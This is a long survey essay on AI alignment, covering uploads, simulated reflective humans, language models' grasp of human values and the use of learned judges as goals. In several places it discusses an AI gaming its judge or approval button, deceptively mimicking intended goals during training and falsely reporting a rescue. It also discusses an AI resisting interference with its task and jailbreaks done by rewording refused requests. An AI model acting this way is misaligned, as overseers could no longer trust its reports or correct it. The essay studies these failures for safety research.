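Another worry was that the AI might influence her answer. If she reasons about what the AI will do with it, the AI's choices could affect what she says, and the AI would prefer a goal that is easy to achieve. The suggested remedy was to let no information from the AI into the simulation.

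### Separating the person from the rest of the world

Christiano (2011) described a more basic problem in an earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications*. The simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may not be a model of that person.

If the volunteer types 10,000 words a day for a year, at about 10 bits a word, the log contains 36.5 million bits. A list of her synapse strengths would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, some 13 million times as many. A program that merely stores the log is therefore far shorter than one that lists her synapses. The simplicity rule overwhelmingly favours the shorter program, even though it can't predict what she would type next.

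If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, an even shorter program might simulate all of it and read off what the volunteer types. Specifying one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes only about 330 bits. Such a program would reproduce her log perfectly, but we would learn nothing about her in particular from it. It also has no obvious place to insert a new message, since it can only continue the history in which she received the old ones. Recording more data would rule out the program that stores the log but not this one, because the description of the universe would not get any longer.

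Christiano also considered the possibility that an agent with much greater resources is simulating the person. That agent could manipulate the result, and it would have a strong motive to do so if the result determined what a superintelligent AI did.

A defender of the approach thought clever tricks would solve such problems. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson tried to write out the full mathematics of a related plan at Orthogonal, a research group. In their plan, a person receives a question as a large computer file, thinks about it for a limited time and writes an answer of the same size. The person can use the answer to request another session with a different file, so a long investigation can be split into a chain of short sessions. This avoids simulating centuries of life, but each session must pass on everything the next one needs, and the mathematics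 still has to identify one person's answer within a model of the whole world.

### Learning to imitate one person

Cole Wyeth, who defends upload necessity in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, would make the upload through *imitation learning*. Engineers would show a program what a person did in many situations and adjust it until it predicts her actions. Wyeth hopes the program will end up simulating her, because a simulation would also behave as she would in situations outside the training data.

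Yudkowsky had warned against this hope by imagining an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays. Predicting someone is harder than behaving like them. Suppose a woman answers a question in twenty words, at 10 bits a word. A flawless simulation would give a reply she might well have given, but would match her actual reply only about once in 2²⁰⁰ runs. To train the program, engineers need the probability of the actual reply, and a program that can calculate such probabilities must do more than simulate her. It might develop into a superhuman predictor, possibly with its own goals.

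Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks it suggests a remedy. If the program has enough information to determine what the woman will do, a single run of the simulation is also a prediction. He would therefore give the program recordings of her brain activity and other measurements of her body. The program might then merely detect a decision she has already made. To prevent this, he would supply older and older recordings as training continued, so that the program had to work out what happened in her head after each recording.

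Existing recordings would leave much of her behaviour undetermined, since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. Even if they reduced the uncertainty about each word of her reply from 10 bits to 2, a simulation would match all twenty words only about once in a trillion runs. So Wyeth's plan needs less than a complete brain scan, but it may need much better neuroscience than anyone has.

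He would also train the program from scratch, because a large language model may already have abilities that the woman lacks, and training it further to imitate her would not reliably remove them. One commenter reported surprisingly good results from making approximate uploads by giving a language model a very long description of a person. Wyeth doubted that these uploads would behave like the person in unfamiliar situations, and the tests of digital twins support that doubt.

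In a note added at the top of the post, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the program has to predict only the person and nothing of the world around her. If the woman's sister sends her a message and the program doesn't receive it, the program can predict her reaction only by predicting the sister, so it would start to model the sister's life as well. This is close to the problem Christiano found in 2011. Wyeth proposes training the program in a very carefully constructed environment, but he is not sure how difficult that would be. The restriction could also limit what the program learns about the woman, because someone who spends her days in a controlled room has few chances to show how she treats her sister.

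One commenter proposed instead letting an AI learn about the whole world and then extracting its model of the woman. The model could draw on everything the AI had learned about physics and psychology, and it would stay up to date as she changed. The AI could also predict how she would judge something if she had accurate beliefs about it. But somebody would have to find the part of the AI's knowledge that represents her. Wyeth thought this was technically harder than imitation, but that something like it might be needed later, when the copy had to learn from the original how to act in new circumstances.

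Wyeth thinks the copy should be corrigible until it is finished, which means it should treat itself as a partial upload that still needs work and not act on an incomplete idea of what the woman wants. With a perfect scanner, this stage would be unnecessary.

### What the copies might do

In Wyeth's proposal, the simulated copies act themselves, whereas in Christiano's a separate AI adopts the simulated person's verdict. Wyeth's copies become more capable by running faster. Several commenters doubted that the copies' values would survive this.

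One commenter said that his own values had changed over ten years and that a copy of him running faster would diverge sooner. At 100 times normal speed, ten years of experience take about five weeks. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly trivial, because people judge the change by the values they have now. He guessed that only about 10% of the apparent endorsement reflected what the earlier person would have agreed to, and he could imagine a version of himself centuries later that he would find horrifying. Wyeth thinks adults are fairly stable, but he also writes that a copy made once would tend to drift unless it kept studying the original.

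The objection applies even more strongly to a simulated person who reflects for centuries. She is supposed to change her mind because she has learned something, not because she is bored or lonely. The builders can't freeze her values without preventing the reflection, so they have to create conditions that allow good changes and prevent bad ones.

Other commenters worried more about power. One feared that people would keep copies on private servers and do whatever they liked to them undetected. He thought large differences in power had always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever. Another recalled meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and said that an AI perfectly aligned with such a man would still threaten humanity. Once the technology was well tested, Wyeth would copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps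 everyone, so that the decent copies could restrain the others, as people do now.

That defence assumes that copies of people stay in charge. The same commenter imagined a rival company building non-human minds that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. A company that used only faithful copies would probably lose. Wyeth suggested that regulators might ban reckless modifications, or that copies might find safe ways to improve themselves. Both are possible, but uploading doesn't solve the problem of improving a mind without altering its goal, which is one of the tasks Yudkowsky set out in 2004.

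Another objection was that some copies may never work out what they ought to want. A commenter was scared of what such people might do with the resources of whole galaxies. Wyeth proposed selecting the first few batches for philosophical competence. The commenter answered that philosophers are disproportionately atheists, so much of the public would oppose the selection. He also asked why the first batch, once it had power, would upload anybody else. Wyeth could not guarantee that it would. He said that if he were in the first batch, he would probably upload a lot of rationalists (as many LessWrong users call themselves) in the second, which is candid but unlikely to reassure anyone else.

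### Three ways to deal with unsolved philosophy

Wei Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, offers a way to classify these plans. He argues that an AI meant to make the best use of the universe needs answers to questions in nearly every major area of philosophy, including ethics, consciousness and decision theory. He sees three ways for its builders to provide them:

- With **normative AI**, the builders solve all the philosophical problems first and program in the answers.
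- With **black-box metaphilosophical AI**, the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to get answers, and nobody needs to understand how philosophers reach them.
- With **white-box metaphilosophical AI**, the builders understand philosophical thinking well enough to write it as an algorithm.

Normative AI requires its builders to foresee every philosophical question that will matter until the end of the universe. The white-box approach avoids this. Dai thinks it may be the most promising approach, mainly because so few people have tried it that nobody has shown it to be impossibly hard, but he sees no sign of progress on it.

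Dai puts Christiano's proposal in the black-box category, and Wyeth's plan belongs there too, because it copies a person's ability to do philosophy without explaining it. Dai objects that people cannot easily test or repair something they don't understand. He adds that Christiano's AI would apparently need superhuman power before it could obtain any philosophical answers, so nobody could test it safely, and it is unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster in the meantime. This second objection is weaker against Wyeth's plan, because the copies would start with roughly human abilities and people could talk to them for years before speeding them up.

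A commenter tried to save the black-box proposal by having people develop brain emulation separately from the AI and test the simulated researchers in the usual ways. They would also test the AI on simpler programs to check that it pursued whatever a given program output. The AI would then protect the researchers from outside dangers for as long as they needed to solve the rest of the problem. Dai replied that the plan would come too late, because crude emulations or brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate emulations. The commenter agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan that avoided emulation.

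Dai would rather make people more intelligent first, for example by selecting embryos. He considers this an ordinary scientific problem that allows trial and error, whereas the builders of a Friendly AI might get only one attempt.

### Whether this only postpones the problem

The LessWrong contributor who wanted scientists to work out human decision-making for themselves thought that plans like Christiano's had "zero practical value". He summarised them as a line of code with two functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and one that asks the model to solve Friendly AI. In his view, the plans assume that these functions exist, although they contain the two hardest parts of the work, copying a person and extrapolating her values. He compared this to dealing with global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the subject.

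He has a good case against anyone who plans to build the uploads first. He argued that by the time people have the hardware and neuroscience to emulate a human brain, they will most likely already have non-human AI. His case against Christiano is weaker, because a definition doesn't require the thing it defines to exist. One reply argued that an AI on modest hardware could start with the goal of following whatever the simulated person would decide, and improve its estimate of her decisions as it became more capable. This leaves the work of modelling her to the AI.

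The critic's other complaint was that such plans leave extrapolation entirely unspecified. They do, and Christiano intended this. He thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. A defender added that, as far as he could tell, researchers had a workable approach only to delegating the problem, not to solving it directly, and he asked to hear about any direct approach the critic found. That was a reasonable answer in 2012, but a workable direct method would remove much of the reason for delegating the problem.

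Another participant pointed out that uploads could try to solve friendliness only in the same sense that living researchers can, so having them "doesn't get us any closer to the solution". The reply was that uploads would have more time. In the most favourable case, they would form a *singleton*, a single authority with no serious rivals. They could then prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, keep their own values stable more easily than an AI could, and work carefully. At 100 times normal speed, they could do 500 years of thinking in five years.

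The objector replied that uploads would more likely race each other, with some working on friendliness while others, just as fast, built whatever AI they could. Fast uploads might also seize control for bad purposes without building an AI. To prevent this, a team committed to friendliness would have to be uploaded and running before anyone else, so it would need to prepare before the technology was ready.

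Christiano's simulated volunteer doesn't have to race any rivals, because her centuries of reflection are part of a definition and take no time in the real world. The AI in the real world does face time pressure, since it has to behave acceptably while its estimate of her verdict is still poor. More time for reflection also helps only if people use it to make progress. Philosophers have made some progress, and nobody has shown that a newly built AI could, which is a reason to keep human minds in the process. But another 500 years of human philosophy might only produce more disagreement.

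### Models that may be people

All these plans depend on simulating a person who can think, learn and change her mind. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky warned that such a simulation might itself be a person who can suffer or die.

He compares the AI to early astronomers, who described the planets' motions with arrangements of circles that did not much resemble the solar system. Their successors made far better predictions by simulating simplified planets from moment to moment. An AI trying to predict people as well as possible may likewise end up simulating them in detail. To predict what a man says about his conscious experience, its model may have to contain whatever makes him say it. The model might then be conscious for the same reason as the man, even if it was not an accurate copy of him.

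The model could therefore be a person without being an upload. If the simplest possible conscious mind is much simpler than a human one, an AI might create such people long before premise 5 applied, and without anyone intending it. An AI considers many hypotheses and discards most of them, so the number of these people could be enormous. Yudkowsky describes them as people who die when the AI disproves them. If an AI tried a thousand detailed models of each of eight billion people, it would delete nearly all of the eight trillion models it made.

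Yudkowsky wanted a test, called a *nonperson predicate*, that an AI could apply before running a model. The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that the model is not a person. A test that always returned 1 would never endanger anybody, but it would forbid every model. Builders could combine several tests and run a model if any of them returned 0. One test might quickly clear models of weather and traffic, and a more specialised one might clear rough models of shoppers. Yudkowsky had no useful test to offer. He thought that designing one would in principle require only part of a theory of consciousness, but he suspected that in practice nobody could work out that part without working out the rest.

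Even a good test would create a difficulty for Christiano and Wyeth. It would probably return 1 for a simulated woman who can reflect on her life for centuries, because she would have nearly everything that makes real people matter morally. The AI could avoid harming her by estimating her verdict without running the simulation, but an estimate reliable enough to decide the future might need a model detailed enough to be a person. A cruder model would raise fewer moral concerns, but it would also be a less reliable guide to what people value.

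The builders could also accept that she is a person and treat her well. They would have to ask for the volunteer's consent beforehand, although it might not bind a copy who wakes up in a strange room with a very long task. Wyeth says that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might reasonably turn against its original, so treating her well is partly a safety measure. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue more generally that the effort to make AI safe can conflict with the duty not to mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Engineers normally delete a faulty program and start again, but the builders could not do that to a simulated person whose verdict looked wrong.

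## Whether language models already know what people value

A language model learns by predicting text, and in much of that text people praise, blame, advise or apologise. By 2023 the best models answered most everyday moral questions sensibly, although their developers had not scanned anybody's brain. This seems to refute premise 5, that sufficiently accurate models of people are in effect uploads. A defender of the premise has to say what a language model lacks. It might have learned too little about what people value, or it might have learned enough but nobody can turn what it learned into an AI's goal.

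### Barnett's claim and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) challenged Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Barnett, they had expected it to be difficult first to specify a function that rates any outcome roughly as an ordinary person would, and then to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that the specification was easier than the Institute had said. He expected that somebody could soon show an outcome to a successor of GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and treat the answer as the function's output.

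GPT-4 gives its judgement about human values to anyone who asks, and it usually does what people mean. Another AI might understand those values but lie about them or keep silent, and then nobody could use that understanding. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse gets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about people, or that the Institute had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

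Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for a different reason.

Discussing his story about the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky also guessed that an AI's preferences would need between a hundred and a billion bits of information about what people want, and used 13,333 as an example. The story doesn't rule out having people type 13,333 yes-or-no answers to supply these bits, which would take about 37 hours at ten seconds each. It doesn't cover how to make the answers determine what the AI pursues.

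His range counts against premise 5, because even its upper limit is only about 1/470,000 of the estimated storage capacity of a brain's synapses. So the best-known defender of the complexity of value doesn't seem to think that a description of someone's values must be as long as a description of her mind. The range is only a guess, but it shows that his argument about complexity doesn't depend on values being as complex as a mind.

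### What the earlier texts support

In Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, the narrator wishes for a superintelligent genie to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the genie cannot have been too stupid to understand him, too weak to help, or cruel enough to want this. Bensinger explains that the genie fully understood the wish but did not have the goal of doing what the narrator meant. Its programmers had to write its goal while it was still a simple "seed" program, and its later understanding gave it no reason to replace that goal.

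This supports Yudkowsky's account of what the Institute believed about superintelligence, but the essay also describes the difficulty that Barnett says the Institute expected. Programmers might tell a seed AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means. They would have to write this instruction in code, using whatever signs of friendliness they could think of, and Bensinger warns that one slightly wrong sign could be fatal. He adds that the seed could improve itself with programming skill alone, without understanding people. Getting an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" seemed to him at least as hard as programming friendliness directly.

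*Magical Categories* (2008) supports Barnett more strongly. Yudkowsky writes that beginners see Friendly AI as a problem of forcing an AI to obey, whereas the real problem is "one of communication". People have to convey the boundaries of a category like "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that Hibbard planned to build the learned category into the AI's goal, so communicating it meant putting it into the goal. But most of the essay is about why a machine would learn the wrong category from examples.

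*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) separates the difficulty of getting an AI to understand what its makers intended from the difficulty of getting it to act accordingly. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. Similarly, an AI that works out what its makers intended has no automatic reason to do it. Soares also wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human being is "no easy task".

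So the texts support Barnett's claim that the Institute's writers considered specifying human values a serious difficulty in its own right. They do not support the claim, which Barnett never made, that the Institute expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky oversimplifies *Magical Categories* when he says that the Institute was always talking about getting values into an AI's preferences and never into its predictions.

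The writers were mistaken mainly about the order of events. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. The remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other, not about how to make AI friendly. But if AI gains understanding only just before overwhelming power, nobody has time to use that understanding to make it friendly. A participant in the later debate called this the old paradox that an AI must understand people before it can care about them, but an AI capable enough to understand them is deadly if it doesn't care. GPT-4 understood a good deal without being able to overpower anyone, so researchers could at least try to build on that understanding.

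### Why good answers are weak evidence of good goals

One defender of the Institute's view argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. If an AI is wrong about chemistry, its experiments fail, and the flaw in reasoning behind the mistake will probably cause others. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can be as good at chemistry as one that cares.

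His opponent answered that trainers can penalise any kind of mistake. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, a model loses as much by behaving badly as by getting its facts wrong. A model that has learned never to lie will be marked down for telling the truth to a murderer looking for his victim, and so it will learn the exceptions. Training can teach a great deal of moral detail this way. The defender replied that an AI with some unrelated goal might realise what its trainers wanted and provide it for as long as that was useful. Its answers during training would match those of an AI that had the intended goal, so the trainers could not tell the two apart by marking answers.

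Another participant doubted that a better understanding of the world makes an AI any more likely to adopt the intended goal. Suppose it takes 30 bits to pick out "what people value" in the AI's model of the world, and 20 bits to pick out "whatever the trainers score highly". As the model improves, these figures might fall to 15 and 5. If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, the score-seeking goal is still about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as likely. The real figures are unknown, and training may not favour simplicity in this way. The example shows only that making human values easier to pick out is not enough if competing goals become easier to pick out as well.

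Barnett agreed with this summary of his view: human values may be complicated, but the instruction "ask GPT what is good" is very short. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is short too, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger knows nothing about the decision, takes minutes to reply and may be much less intelligent than the AI, whereas engineers might connect a language model to the AI closely enough for it to share what the AI knows. But the critic was right that a short instruction does little to show that the problem is solved. It also matters how good the answers are, whether they stay good when an AI tries hard to get favourable ones, and whether the AI acts on them.

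### How well models reproduce human moral judgement

A reliable moral judge has to change its verdict when the facts change and keep it when only the wording changes. Recent tests have found language models failing at each.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. For example, it changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". People and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated both versions on a scale where positive numbers mean moral and negative numbers mean immoral. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, but −0.32 to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children. The model's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

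The model may have given the answer that usually goes with a familiar sentence about paying debts. If so, it would score well on the original scenarios without making the judgement that people make. Larger and newer models may well take the hungry children into account, but a test made only of well-known scenarios could not show whether they do.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the opposite fault. The researchers added emotional cues to everyday situations and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale. Positive emotions raised the ratings by up to 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. When the models could answer only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the emotional cues reversed up to 20% of their answers. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. The more capable models were less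 susceptible, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on stories in which a narrator asks whether she is in the wrong. One kind of edit made the narrator blame herself. In one story, "I feel like I messed up here" replaced a question about whether she was being a bratty little sister. These edits reversed 10.5% of verdicts. A reversal can be reasonable, since a narrator who blames herself may know something the story leaves out. But if she is only unusually hard on herself, the reversal reflects her tone instead of her conduct.

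It therefore helps to know how much people change their own minds. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared people and models on 20 scenarios, adding different kinds of context to each. One scenario asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people's preferences shifted moderately, while some models' preferences reversed completely. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also caused complete reversals in models from the GPT-4 and Claude series. These models responded to the same considerations as people but gave them far more weight than people did.

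That standard is uncertain where people disagree. After the change to the debts scenario, human ratings averaged −0.32, with a standard deviation of 2.34. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 45% of people still thought the behaviour more moral than immoral. The model gave nearly the same rating each time, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. Even if that rating had been exactly −0.32, an AI could not have learned from it that people were divided.

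The same difficulty arises between cultures. Suppose most people in one country think adults must obey their parents about whom to marry, and most people in another disagree. A model that gives a single answer must be wrong about one of the countries. It might do better if asked what people in each country think, as the system that predicts European groups' survey answers does on familiar questions. But its predictions would probably be worst for societies that have left little writing to learn from. Even good predictions for every country would not determine which country's view an AI should act on.

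### Cases that no training data covers

*Magical Categories* gives a reason to expect a model that does well on old cases to have trouble with new ones. An AI might have to sort pictures of three pixels, each black or white, into "good" and "bad". There are eight possible pictures and so 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them. If people label five pictures, eight ways of sorting still fit all the labels, one for each possible combination of answers for the other three, and the labels don't favour any of them. With pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible sortings. An AI therefore always needs some built-in tendency to extend its examples in one way instead of another, and that tendency may not match what people had in mind.

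Yudkowsky illustrates this with Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Suppose an AI had learned to tell the living from the dead using only examples from ancient Greece. It could not work out from those examples whether switching off her life support would be murder, because no ancient Greek was ever in her position. Even the people who labelled the examples would not have considered the questions her case raises.

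Language models are much better placed than that imaginary AI. They were trained on the arguments about Schiavo and many similar cases, so they can often extend both human reasoning and human verdicts to new cases. But people wrote those arguments after the cases arose. A superintelligent AI could bring about situations that nobody has argued over, and the model would then have to work out the relevant considerations itself.

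Language models have therefore learned a lot from text about what people value. The evidence is strong for everyday matters, but much weaker for cases with unusual details, for populations that disagree, and for what anyone would think after long reflection.

### Using a learned judge as a goal

Developers already turn this kind of knowledge into a measure that software can use. To train a system that wrote summaries, for example, one group of researchers added a score output to a language model and trained it to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. In principle, an AI could describe the likely result of each plan it considers, have a learned judge like this one score the descriptions, and carry out the plan with the highest score.

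The judge would not have to be perfect if its errors were small. Suppose the true values of the plans follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the judge adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.5. Measured from the average plan, the winning plan's true value will be on average 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 80% of its score. If the AI searches through more plans, the winner's true value will still fall 20% short of its score on average, but the AI will find better plans.

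Rare large errors have a different effect. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that the judge scores above every good plan. If the AI examines 100 plans at random, the chance that it finds one of these disasters is about 0.01%. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is 99.995%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, and a test on a thousand random plans would almost certainly miss the error. A capable AI might need far fewer attempts, because it could study the judge and design a plan that exploits its errors.

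Soares describes a real search for a circuit that would oscillate, or produce a regularly repeating signal. Two researchers reported in 2002 that they had used an algorithm modelled on evolution to design one. The algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The output passed as an oscillation, but the circuit was not generating it. The researchers had not imagined that their test needed to exclude radio reception.

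The same kind of search could exploit Hibbard's recogniser of happiness. An AI built to maximise the recogniser's approvals could mass-produce machines that imitate happiness, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. As with the Outcome Pump, each new rule would block one route, but the AI would still search for whatever scored highest.

The judge may also see only what the AI shows it. Soares imagines someone who asks an AI to hide a friend who is in danger. The AI could abandon the friend, use what it saved to make its owner's life more pleasant, and report that the friend is safe. A judge that read only the report would prefer this to an honest rescue. An AI could also exploit a language model's sensitivity to wording by trying different descriptions of a bad plan until one won approval. If each description had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 88% of the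 time. In practice the chances would not be independent, and the judge would probably resist the most obviously bad plans longest.

Asking a person to check the judge does not remove the problem if the AI is also very persuasive. Soares points out that a search for moral arguments people will accept might find invalid ones that almost nobody can resist. Someone who has just heard such an argument would struggle to tell whether it was valid.

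Barnett was more hopeful about supervision. He thought that evaluating a proposal is usually easier than producing one, and that people could monitor the AI with the help of tools that have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky stressed that any judge has to exist physically. If a person presses a button to show approval, an AI whose goal is to have the button pressed could drug her or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett's method might work well while supervisors can understand and restrain the AI, but it is less clear why it would keep working once they cannot.

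More judges would help to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges each approved one bad plan in a million, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in a trillion. Two language models trained on largely the same text would probably share many of their mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.

A judge that can be fooled may still be useful. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image-recognition software can be fooled by pictures that would not fool a human, yet can be reliable enough for practical work, including on new kinds of picture. Most photographs are not meant to fool it. The essay suggests that AI systems with strange motives might likewise behave well enough, but says it is extremely dangerous to rely on this with AI smarter than people. The comparison is reassuring if the judge only answers ordinary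 questions, but much less so if the AI's goal is to win the judge's approval, because the AI then has a reason to look for cases where the judge is wrong.

People can use a language model's knowledge of values by asking it questions and by training other systems on the scores it gives. Nobody has shown that this knowledge remains a safe guide when a much more capable AI searches for whatever the model scores highest.

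### Whether the AI acts on what it knows

A language model that follows instructions does more than predict what people want, though Barnett's critics sometimes wrote as if models only predict. If someone asks for a polite letter to a landlord, the model writes one. One participant said that current models do care about people's preferences, in the sense that matters for such tasks, and that the difficulty was always to make powerful AI care *robustly*. Such an AI would have no competing goals, would extend what it had learned to new situations correctly, and would not go wrong when it worked for a long time with much greater power.

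Small failures show that a model can have knowledge without acting on it. At the time of the debate, models tended to write rhyming poems for people who had asked for poems that did not rhyme, even though they may have been able to recognize the rhymes. More seriously, users could often get a model to provide a dangerous recipe by rewording a request that it had refused. The recipe was just as dangerous after the rewording, and the model might have identified it as dangerous if asked.

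Other participants thought it premature to say what a language model wants. One asked what anyone knew about GPT-4's internals that would show it was predicting human preferences rather than acting on its own preferences. Behaviour alone may not answer this, for the same reason that it could not show whether the woman who takes cake likes it. Decent behaviour in ordinary use is evidence that training can produce decent behaviour there, but it does not establish that a far more capable AI would act on human values when it had the power to do something else.

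An upload might have an advantage here. One sceptic said he would readily accept that a whole brain emulation had preferences and values just as people do, but he doubted that GPT-4 had anything comparable. A faithful copy of a kind woman would be kind as well as know what kindness requires, at least at first, because the process that made her act on her values would be running in the copy. Language models have weakened the case for uploads as a source of knowledge, but they have not removed this reason for wanting one. This reason supports the claim that uploads could help make an AI friendly, but it leaves open whether some kind of training could produce an AI that cares as reliably.

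## Whether an AI can be safe with a rough model of human values, or none

The rest of the argument depends on Premise 1, that what people value must determine the AI's goal. If an AI can be useful and safe without aiming at human values as a whole, its builders don't need an accurate model of those values, and it doesn't matter whether such a model would be an upload. Researchers have proposed several ways to do without an accurate model. An AI might use a rough model of what people value and ask them whenever the model may not apply. It might do only limited tasks. Or it might be corrigible, so that its operators can correct its mistakes, including mistakes about what they value.

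### Asking when the model may be wrong

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. People often suggest avoiding this by giving the AI many possible models of human values, each with a probability, instead of one model that may be wrong. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a LessWrong post, questions whether this is enough.

Suppose an AI has ten equally likely models of what a woman values and must choose between two plans. An ordinary plan scores 8 on every model. An unusual plan scores 10 on nine of them and 0, meaning a catastrophe, on the tenth. The unusual plan has the higher average, 9, so an AI that maximises the average will choose it even if the tenth model is correct. The post calls such a model outvoted. Its first estimate is that the correct model needs more than half of the total probability to be certain of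 affecting the choice at all, although plausible models usually agree on enough to reduce the danger.

A commenter replied that the AI should ask the woman whether the tenth model is correct. If she can tell it, the AI will choose the unusual plan nine times out of ten and the ordinary plan otherwise. The expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so asking is worthwhile unless it lowers the score by more than 0.8. The AI would keep asking until its remaining models agreed about the situations it was likely to meet, and start again when something unfamiliar happened.

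On this proposal, if the woman would veto a plan, at least one of the AI's models has to veto it too, but none of the models has to be correct. A collection of crude models might meet this standard, which is far lower than the one in premise 5 (that sufficiently accurate models are in effect uploads).

The commenter had yet to see a problem in Friendly AI that couldn't somehow be reduced to calibrated learning. An AI is calibrated, in the commenter's sense, if its confidence matches its actual knowledge. When it meets something unlike anything it has seen, it becomes very uncertain and puts a high value on asking its overseer. If friendliness reduced to this, the builders would need a better learning algorithm and someone to answer the AI's questions, but they wouldn't need to scan a brain.

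In the post, "calibrated" has a narrower sense and describes an AI that corrects its systematic mistakes. If plans that it scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it learns to give such plans lower scores. This does not help much in extreme situations that the AI has rarely encountered, because it has few mistakes to learn from.

The author also thought that asking would eventually stop being worthwhile, because an AI cannot use a galaxy's resources to learn finer and finer details of what people prefer. If no worthwhile question would tell it whether the tenth model is correct, it again has to choose between averages of 9 and 8, and it takes the gamble.

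In response, the commenter imagined someone looking after a pet alien that can communicate only a little about its wishes. The owner has an unusual idea that, according to his theories so far, should delight the alien. Before trying it, he should look for another theory that fits everything he has observed but predicts that the idea will kill the alien. An AI could test its own plans this way. The method fails if the AI overlooks the true theory, though a more intelligent AI should miss fewer theories.

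Builders could also have the AI multiply the ten scores instead of averaging them, so that a single 0 would rule out the unusual plan. However, one absurd model that gave every plan a 0 would then make all plans look equally bad.

Another method, *quantilization*, picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of familiar plans, such as plans that people might propose. If one plan in a million is a disaster that outscores every good plan, as in the example of the learned judge, an AI that picks from the top 1% has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disaster. Over 10,000 such choices, though, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 63%. The AI also gives up the exceptional plans that might have been the reason for building it.

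Asking also assumes that people can answer. In a related discussion, a participant worried that the AI would be most uncertain about the hardest questions, so it would keep asking people things they cannot judge well and treat their answers as strong evidence.

The same participant distinguished several things that "learning well" can mean. Suppose a program learns from a teacher to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary. It might do well on new examples of those numbers but fail on 33. A calibrated program would at least recognize that 33 was new and ask about it. But if the teacher always gets 17 wrong, the program may learn the mistake and be very confident in it. A calibrated AI could likewise learn exactly what people would say without learning where they are mistaken, as with Fred and the two boxes. Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense therefore requires more than calibrated learning. An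 AI that only has to avoid plans people would object to might need little beyond calibrated learning.

The commenter accepted that overseers lack the time to reflect fully on their values, and proposed that the AI remain open to changes in its goal, since "corrigibility lets us procrastinate on moral philosophy".

### Limited tasks

An AI that designs a shelf bracket needs to know what the customer wants from a bracket, which is a tiny part of what she values. It can leave the rest, such as her friendships and politics, alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in their model that a goal that omits most of what people care about can be safe if the AI leaves the omitted things as they are.

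A modest goal does not always lead to modest behaviour. The enchanted broom in *Fantasia* only had to fill a cauldron. If an AI maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, and another bucket raises that probability from 99% to 99.9%, it has a reason to keep pouring and to stop anyone from taking the bucket away. Its builders could tell it to accept any plan with a 95% chance of success, and limit it to twenty buckets and one hour. Limits on time, money and materials are useful because people can state them without describing human values, though someone still has to choose limits that suit the situation.

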